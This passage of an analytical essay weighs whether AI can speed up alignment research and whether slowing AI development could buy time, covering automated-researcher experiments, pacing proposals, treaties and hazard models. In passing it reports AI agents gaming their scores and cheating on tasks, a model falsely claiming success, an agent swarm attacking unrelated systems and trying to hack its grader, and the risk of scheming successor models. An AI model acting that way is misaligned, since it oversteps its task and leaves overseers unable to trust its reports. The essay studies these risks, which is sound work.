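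METR also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The result surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Forecasters have since taken METR's findings into account, so a three-year estimate for d already includes some of this acceleration, and halving it again would count that part twice.

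Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The larger speed-up that METR found is still possible, since AI also helps people with the work they lead.

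There are more striking examples in mathematics. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) discusses a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra, which people found with the AI model Fable. He notes that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

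On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026).

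These results weaken Soares's argument that parts of alignment research will take a long time because they need new concepts. AI has now found ideas that mathematicians had missed for decades, so the fact that a problem has been unsolved for a long time is no longer good evidence that it will take much longer. But in each case somebody had already stated the problem exactly, and people or programs could check the answer, while alignment researchers often have neither an exact problem nor a way to check a solution.

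### Claude as an alignment researcher

The first of two experiments at Anthropic took up the Superalignment team's problem of training a model with a less capable supervisor. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as the teacher and one about eight times its size as the student. Both had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

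(student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the student's score after training on correct answers. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's score.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which could propose ideas, write code, run experiments and share their findings on a forum. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents did much better when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction, because otherwise they all soon tried the same few ideas.

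The result didn't carry over completely. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

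The second experiment, from August 2026, covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and the invention of facts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set up five agents for each fault, all based on Claude Opus 4.8. After an initial survey of the literature, each agent repeated the same steps for up to 48 hours:

1. It reads what the other agents have tried and chooses a new method.
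2. It writes a short paper that explains the method before seeing any results.
3. A second AI reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small model for about half an hour.
5. A separate program scores the model and discards the method if the model has become clearly less capable.

A method's score on each benchmark is the percentage of the gap it closes between the original model's result and a perfect one. The program combines the scores from three to five benchmarks using their geometric mean, so uneven results lower the overall score. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%.

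The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, their leading method also improved a benchmark that had been hidden from them. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

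Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds a test closer to what the company would eventually need. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before Opus had received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. The company didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. It found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the roughly 1,600 transcripts it reviewed from the main experiment.

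People already know how to recognise and measure all these faults. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). So far, then, AI has mostly shown that it can improve simple solutions quickly. That is valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster AI could find a strong solution that nobody can yet describe.

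Such a search would need judgment, and there is a little evidence about how good AI's judgment is. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose what to do next at difficult moments in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is quick improvement, but choosing the next experiment is easier than choosing the right theory.

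### Work that machines can check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks from "fuzzy" ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task lacks one, and experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The hard ones are those where people's judgment is systematically wrong.

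AI should speed up the crisp parts of a research programme most, because it can try thousands of answers and keep the ones that pass. Each of the strong programmes has both kinds of work:

| Programme | Work that AI could speed up most | Work that still needs difficult judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Proving what follows from a definition | Deciding whether the definition describes a safe agent |
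| Mechanistic interpretability | Labelling features and tracing circuits | Deciding whether a clean result rules out deception |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Finding proofs and certificates | Defining harm and checking the world model against reality |
| Weak-to-strong training | Comparing training methods on questions with known answers | Deciding whether the best method will work where nobody knows the answers |

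Logical induction shows the difference between proving theorems and finding the right definition. Once Garrabrant and colleagues had defined a logical inductor, its properties could be proved as theorems, and today's models might prove similar theorems in hours. But a proof checker could not have shown that a market in mathematical statements was a good way to think about uncertainty. Even if AI suggested many definitions, somebody would still have to recognise the right one.

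This limits the total speed-up. Suppose that half of a ten-year programme is crisp and that AI makes this half ten times as fast. The programme then takes 5.5 years and has a 35% chance of finishing before dangerous AI arrives, up from 23%. Even if AI did the crisp half instantly, the chance would be only 38%. To make the whole programme three times as fast, AI would have to speed up about 74% of it tenfold.

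AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research. Developers can train a model, test it on a benchmark and soon know whether a change worked. Alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they must rely on indirect evidence. If capability research becomes three times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast, the chance that the alignment research finishes in time falls to 17%.

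Developers can offset some of this by giving more of their AI researchers and computing power to safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. Anthropic's September measurements cover how it allocates computing power, but halfway through METR's assessment, the company dropped a planned independent check of the split between capabilities and safety.

### Trusting an AI researcher before alignment is solved

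An AI that does alignment research could itself be misaligned and do the work badly on purpose. Using AI for this research therefore seems to require solving alignment first.

Jan Leike, formerly of the Superalignment team and now head of alignment science at Anthropic, replies in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They need a model about as good as they are at alignment research, and enough reason to trust it. They can understand its work because it is in their own field. Leike also told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, so they don't have to get everything right on the first attempt.

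Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a series of essays on the alignment problem in 2025, treats a safe automated alignment researcher as a "waystation", an intermediate goal that would make the rest of the work easier. He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety research is a heat lamp that removes the slime safely, and risk evaluation is a weak torch for finding it. The explorers also need the self-control to stop until the way is clear. Developers are safe as long as their most powerful AI stays within the range they know how to handle.

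The picture explains why Carlsmith wants AI to help with more than alignment techniques. A better lamp is of limited use to explorers who can't see the slime. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes that people first automate empirical research, which involves experiments and measurable results, and use much of it to improve how they evaluate AI's work. This could then help them trust AI with conceptual research, where they can't simply run a test. The proposal partly answers the circularity objection, because the first AI researchers wouldn't have to be trustworthy on every question.

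Bowkis and colleagues describe how such a plan would continue. People and one generation of AI collect evidence that the next generation isn't scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the next generation joins the work and helps to assess its own successor, and people gradually hand over more of the research. Smaller steps make each assessment easier but require more assessments. If researchers have a 95% chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake spoils everything after it, they have only about a 60% chance of getting through ten generations.

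Anthropic's test with Sonnet 5 is an early version of one such step. A weaker model was able to correct a stronger one, which is encouraging, but people could still check the result against benchmarks they understood. The later steps would depend on evidence people might not be able to evaluate.

### Errors that nobody notices

The plan can also fail when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without sabotage, automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe.

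Training on human feedback rewards a model for research that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones people don't spot. An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. It can produce far more work than people have time to read, and it might eventually rely on arguments they can't follow. Models already give false impressions of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

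Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose we start with even odds that a new model is scheming, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, the last nine may add no evidence, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming at about 33%. Papers written by copies of one AI are likely to overlap in this way because the copies share their training and blind spots, and the overlap may be hard to detect.

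Human researchers make mistakes and share assumptions too. Researchers in other sciences usually correct their errors because a later experiment fails or a machine doesn't work, but in alignment the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose their ten faults partly because of it. Where a benchmark exists, a method can be judged by its score rather than by whether a person finds it convincing. This makes automation safer for measurable faults, though someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck as AI takes over the experiments.

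For harder questions, Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both of which need research. People could train AI on tasks they can check and learn to predict when its good performance will carry over to tasks they can't. Or they could break a difficult judgment into easier ones, as in debate and other forms of scalable oversight. One way to test these remedies is to give an AI the records of a research project that ended after its training cutoff and see whether it reaches the experts' conclusions. This would at least show how often AI makes fuzzy judgments well on questions that people have already answered.

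### Experiments, adoption and the last few months

Even thousands of AI agents doing research would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Each training run in the weak-to-strong study took less than two hours because the models were small. Wen and colleagues suggest that enough agents could compress months of human research into hours, but an experiment on one of the largest models can take much longer. The failed transfer to Sonnet 4 shows why researchers can't rely on small models alone. Chen and colleagues let the search run for a week when they ran agents on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. More computing power lets agents run more experiments at once, but that doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

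Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, raises a different timing problem in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025). The plan to build an AI scientist and have it solve alignment assumes a period in which the AI scientist exists but dangerous AI doesn't. Barak doubts there will be such a period. AI improves unevenly and many developers compete, so by the time an AI is better than people at safety research, companies will already be using similar systems where mistakes can do great harm.

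The chance of success depends heavily on how long AI can speed up the research before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose that AI makes a ten-year research programme ten times as fast, but only for the final w years before that point. The chance that the research succeeds during those years is 1 − e<sup>−w</sup>, which is 63% for one year, 39% for six months and 8% for one month. A developer that expects a short period would need to have the experiments, tests and computing power ready before it starts.

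Barak also thinks no single brilliant idea will make AI safe. He compares AI safety to computer security, where defence takes many layers and new knowledge spreads slowly. In 1996, researchers knew about weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data hasn't changed. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. So even if an AI scientist found a solution in time, people could adopt it too late.

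He does expect AI to make safety researchers much more productive. He recommends that developers always spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety, instead of waiting to use advanced AI for safety before they use it for anything else. This wouldn't guarantee that alignment research keeps up, since it may be harder to automate, but it would stop developers from depriving it of resources as capability work accelerates.

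The AI Futures Project accepts that AI will soon do much of AI research, but is sceptical that it can do the slow safety research in time. Responding to Amodei on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans for accelerating safety research "nebulous". He and his colleagues doubt that, even with AI's help, researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

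The simple model gives similar results if the aim is a very small risk. For a 90% chance of finishing in time, a ten-year programme would have to run 30 times as fast while capability work stayed at its present speed. If the research ran only three times as fast, the same chance would require an average wait of 30 years for dangerous AI.

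## Can slowing AI development buy the time that strong solutions need?

If researchers can't work fast enough, people could try to delay dangerous AI. A slowdown is a simple solution in Turchin's sense, but unlike a filter or an audit, it works by postponing the danger. It doesn't remove the danger, so its strength depends on what researchers achieve in the extra time.

### Three proposals

Anthropic's chief executive made the mildest of three prominent proposals in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology through experiments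 on bacteria. He believes today's models are much better subjects, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Two things convinced Amodei to call for a slowdown. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded them. The attacks did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

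His plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading company, with roughly the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

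In November, Amodei also proposed that a company that develops a significantly more capable model be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent a chain of models in which each builds the next and no person understands what is happening. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day waiting period.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreeing in 2029 not to race towards it. Companies then publish all their AI research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and they move slowly towards superintelligence together. Each side can destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call this "Plan A" and stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

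An alignment roadmap accompanies the plan. In the roadmap's fourth phase, people hand off the remaining work to AI systems they have reason to trust. The roadmap assumes a much shorter lead than Plan A would provide. Plan A would give many people years to study AIs of roughly human ability before anyone built something stronger.

MIRI's proposal is the strictest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they say could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. Its main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

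- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, developers are free to train what they like.

These limits are low enough to stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

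### How much time, and what it is worth

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay AI development. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement to a model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are median estimates with large uncertainty.

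The rule works because researchers have to use an older model. When models improve slowly, the old one is almost as good as the new one and the company loses little. As progress speeds up, the gap grows, which probably explains why the later milestone moves more. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run has a much smaller effect, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland's model puts the effect at two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

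To see what such delays are worth, we can return to the base case, in which the research takes an average of ten years and dangerous AI arrives in an average of three. Delaying dangerous AI helps researchers as much as a grace period of the same length after it arrives, so the formula for a grace period gives the chance that they finish in time:

| Delay | Research at present speed | With a fixed two-year minimum | Research three times as fast |
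|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 12% | 47% |
| 4 weeks (14-day waiting period) | 24% | 12% | 49% |
| 5 months (60 to 90 days, high estimate) | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| 1 year | 30% | 17% | 61% |
| 2 years (the most Amodei mentions) | 37% | 23% | 71% |
| 10 years (Plan A) | 72% | 65% | 97% |
| 20 years (a long halt) | 90% | 87% | over 99% |

A delay of a few months barely changes the result, and a 90% chance of success requires a delay of about 20 years. This agrees with Lifland's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He therefore thinks such a long slowdown would need an agreement with China, whose companies are nowhere near that far behind.

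Delay and faster research also reinforce each other. A two-year delay with research three times as fast gives 71%, almost the same as a ten-year delay with research at its current speed. Amodei's hopes for a year or two are therefore reasonable if AI can speed up alignment research that much while dangerous AI stays three years away. This would be hard, because the same AI would also speed up capability research unless something like a waiting period prevented it.

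A delay also provides serial time, which additional researchers can't provide. If the research can't succeed in its first two years, a two-year delay restores the 23% chance.

These figures assume that alignment research continues at the same speed during the delay. Some critics doubt this, because researchers learn much of what they know from new models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general system to study and worked mainly on theory. If research ran at half speed during a ten-year pause, the chance of success would be 53% instead of 72%. The objection is weaker now, because researchers already have models that they are far from understanding. It also applies less to Plan A, under which models keep improving slowly, than to MIRI's halt.

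### Checking that everyone has slowed down

The United States and China would each want proof that the other was keeping to an agreement. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were doing what their owners said. They would also have to find any large groups of undeclared chips.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track, because few companies can make them and training a leading model takes thousands. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how inspectors could find them. Most AI chips are in data centres so large that they use the output of whole power plants. Inspectors could trace most of the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which makes them. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

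Whether that is enough depends more on how scattered the missing chips are than on exactly how many there are. If the world had 20 million chips like Nvidia's H100, each doing 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips. Together in one place, they could reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two hours, but they would need several hundred megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. MIRI's treaty would allow groups of up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, and a group of 16 would take about four years to reach the limit.

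*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Some could be verified with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. Rules for AI development in declared data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort, partly by installing specialised hardware used only for verification.

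Other rules need quite different checks. The next table draws on Scher and colleagues' treaty and on the economist Li Gan's comparison of pacing rules.

| Rule | What somebody has to check | How well people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on large training runs | Where chips are and whether they are training a model | Inspectors on site can do much of this; tamper-resistant monitors on the chips still need development |
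| Restrictions on research | What researchers are working on | Mainly through interviews and whistleblowers |
| Waiting period | Which model a company uses for capability research | Evaluators inside the company could see this |
| Minimum share of computing power for safety | How the company classifies its work | Hard, because safety and capability research overlap |
| Cap on monthly risk | The probability of a catastrophe | Nobody has a reliable method |

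A slowdown is therefore a simple solution with some complex parts. Governments could begin with inspectors, whose methods are familiar, and use automatic monitors when they become available. For example, engineers are considering chips that use a secret key to prove their approximate location, but they would have to ensure that nobody can extract the key. Better tools would let countries check more while revealing fewer secrets and interrupting permitted work less often.

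Limits on computing power also weaken as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given level of capability halved every year, after ten years 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve as much as 10<sup>27</sup> do now. This is why MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as hardware, although research is much harder to inspect. The coalition could also lower its limits, but it would then have to monitor many more computers.

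In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. In the version published in conference proceedings in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will did not exist. One reader of *AI 2040* similarly objected that Plan A seems to assume political leaders will accept the AI safety community's picture of a race to superintelligence by 2028. Waiting for them to accept it makes verification harder, because chips continue to spread.

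### When safety research adds up

The base case assumes that researchers either have a complex solution in time or get no benefit from it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) of Texas A&M University assumes instead that every month of safety research leaves some lasting protection. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to limit how far development falls behind schedule.

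His model covers leading AI companies from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, and a company divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model.

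The danger comes from two kinds of hazard. State hazard, h, is the danger of operating a model at a given level of capability, and it builds up for as long as people run the model. Step hazard, k, is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. If v is the speed at which capability grows, the monthly hazard is:

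λ = (h + kv) × e<sup>−S</sup>

A pause sets v to zero, which removes the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards. If the monthly hazards add up to H over the period, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>.

Gan then works out how much safety knowledge his ceiling requires:

1. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% for each.
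2. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would happen after 11 days on average.
3. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05, which means halving the hazard nearly six times.
4. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would add about 0.236 to S each month. It would need at least 17.2 months.

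Gan allows a delay of up to 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Adding the 18 months of ordinary development gives 30 months. The 17.2 months fit within that only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30). Below that, the company can't keep both promises under any rule. Even 57% may not be enough, since the company must also spend some of its computing power on developing the final model.

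One plan that does work is for the company to spend 12 months using all its computing power for safety research before it develops AI. Its computing power grows fourfold in that time, so it can then develop AI on the original schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in his full-speed scenario.

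Customers would get no service for those 30 months, and few companies could survive that. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a less disruptive version needs only seven and a half months of learning and then gives customers 39% of the computing power. Customers lose 4.1% of the value they would otherwise receive over five years, and a risk of about 8% remains.

#### How far to trust the numbers

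Gan says that his inputs are judgments, not estimates. The 75% risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Other forecasters put the risk much lower, including AI researchers, whose median answers in surveys are 5% to 10%. A lower risk would not change the 57% or the 69%, because Gan sets the ceiling in proportion to the risk.

The productivity of safety research matters more, and nobody has measured it. Gan infers it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a system of safety reviews would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. He treats this system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive research must be to have that effect. The fall to 8% therefore follows from a judgment about how much a slowdown would help, so it can't serve as independent evidence that a slowdown would help that much.

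If safety research is less productive than this, the time needed grows quickly. Suppose a company that slows down whenever it must to obey the ceiling loses 12 months at the productivity Gan assumes. It would lose 25 months at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter, by which time a rival would have taken the lead. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because people would live longer with each dangerous model. Under that assumption, a rule that limits capability research raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in one version of Gan's scenario.

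The model shows why people disagree so much about short delays. In the base case, a one-year delay raises the chance of finishing in time only from 23% to 30%. In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because unfinished research still protects people. People who expect safety to come from many small improvements therefore have good reason to want even a short delay, but those waiting for a breakthrough need a long one.

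### Stopping alone

A worldwide agreement may never come, so a single company or country may have to decide whether to stop without one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together, they might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. In February, for a similar reason, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone.

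In late October 2026, Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously should stop developing AI regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should resign, and countries should restrict AI even if others race ahead. He objects that SURA includes no plan for what to do if the race continues. In his fallback, Plan C, the most careful companies halt just short of superintelligence and use their lead for alignment research, but a company that had already stopped would have no lead left to use.

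Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that few people want such a reckless kind of pause. He describes a company that stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Alexander might prefer a company to promise to stop if the others do, but Irving points out that such a promise isn't necessarily easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

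A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Take the base case and give the leading company a six-month lead.

- If it carries on to the brink of dangerous AI and then spends all six months on alignment research, with AI making the research ten times as fast, the chance of success is 53%.
- If it stops for good and nobody follows, its rivals still reach dangerous AI on the same date, but nobody has used advanced AI for alignment in the meantime. The chance is 27%.
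- If its example leads to a ten-year global pause, the chance is 72%.

Stopping for good is then the better choice only if it has at least a 59% chance of bringing about the global pause. For a two-month pause like Irving's, the threshold is only 29%, because the company can resume with four months of its lead left. If advanced AI wouldn't speed up the research at all, stopping alone has no downside in this model. The case for Plan C therefore depends largely on how much AI could help with the research in the last few months.

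Gan's model gives another reason to doubt that waiting until the last moment to pause is wise. In his basic scenario, pausing at the start is best, and pausing after about month 17 of 18 increases the risk because the company is by then running a very dangerous model. Waiting helps if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value. But even when Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month nine, and the gain is small, with the risk falling to 27% instead of 30%.

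In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects on moral grounds that Plan C amounts to racing in practice. Careful companies have to widen their lead before they can use it to pause, so until the final pause they behave exactly like companies that only want to win. He thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. Building dangerous AI quickly because you trust yourself more than your rivals fails that test, since everyone would race if every group did it.

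Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause by governments and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as accepting some risk that those companies would fail to agree to pause. This risk matters because a company that races ahead and then doesn't stop has only brought dangerous AI closer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause may not happen and that a fallback would be valuable. But he expects reasonable forms of stopping to also improve the fallback's chances, and he thinks employees who resign publicly do raise awareness. Lifland proposes that a whole country do something similar to Irving's pause. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate.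 It would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

Countries that refuse to join are also a problem for an international agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that it could work without them, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter AI projects elsewhere. This is plausible while only a few companies can make such chips, but it would become less plausible if other countries built their own factories or learned to do more with older hardware.

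### The price of waiting

Slowing AI development has a downside even if it works perfectly. If advanced AI would speed up medicine, some people it could have saved will die during a slowdown. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure only a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this drawback seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which mainly considers the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on somebody who will otherwise die of their illness, where even a high risk can be worth accepting. Waiting can still make sense. As Gan notes, Bostrom's model allows for several phases, and a pause in a later phase can be worth more than an earlier one, since safety research may improve once people have stronger models to study.

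About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7.5% of people. In the base case, the same delay raises the chance of having the complex solution by 49 percentage points, and that solution removes 95% of the risk. The delay would then save more lives than it lost if the chance of extinction without the solution were above about 16%. For a two-year delay, the threshold is about 11%.

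These thresholds are probably too high, because even a superintelligence couldn't immediately prevent every death. They also leave out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a delay. But they show that somebody who cares mainly about people alive now and thinks the risk is only a few per cent could reasonably oppose a long pause.

#### Would a pause end?

Some people fear that a pause would become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on confidence. If a pause scared investors away, restarting would be difficult, and progress would have to rely on computer chips gradually improving. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

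Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development, once paused, would not restart for an extremely long time. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

History offers some support to both. American companies started building almost no nuclear reactors between the late 1970s and 2013, which shows that an industry can stall for decades in one country. Other countries kept building them, so the technology survived. A strictly enforced global agreement would remove this safeguard, so the conditions for ending the agreement matter. MIRI's halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. If researchers never found a convincing way to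 show that development would be safe, governments would have to either make the halt permanent or take a risk they had promised not to take.

A pause could also end too abruptly. Companies might keep buying chips during the pause, or find better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use on a large scale. When the pause ended, they could make several years of progress in a few months, which would leave little time to correct mistakes. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project warn of this. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting chip production during the pause and gradually raising the limits on training afterwards. Plan A avoids part of the problem because companies never stop completely, so they can test their safety methods on each slightly stronger model before building the next.

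## How should effort be divided between simple and complex solutions?

A researcher who spends this year improving a filter can't spend the same year on the theory of value learning. Funders and researchers who think both could help have to decide how much of each to do, and in what order. Two people at Oxford studied the question of order around the time Turchin was drawing his map.

### Which work should come first?

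The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) that an hour of work can be worth far more at one time than at another. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant dangers poorly and may prepare for the wrong one. Somebody could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that regulation mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

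Ord set four reasons for starting early against this:

- Course setting: if people are heading in the wrong direction, they gain more by finding out sooner.
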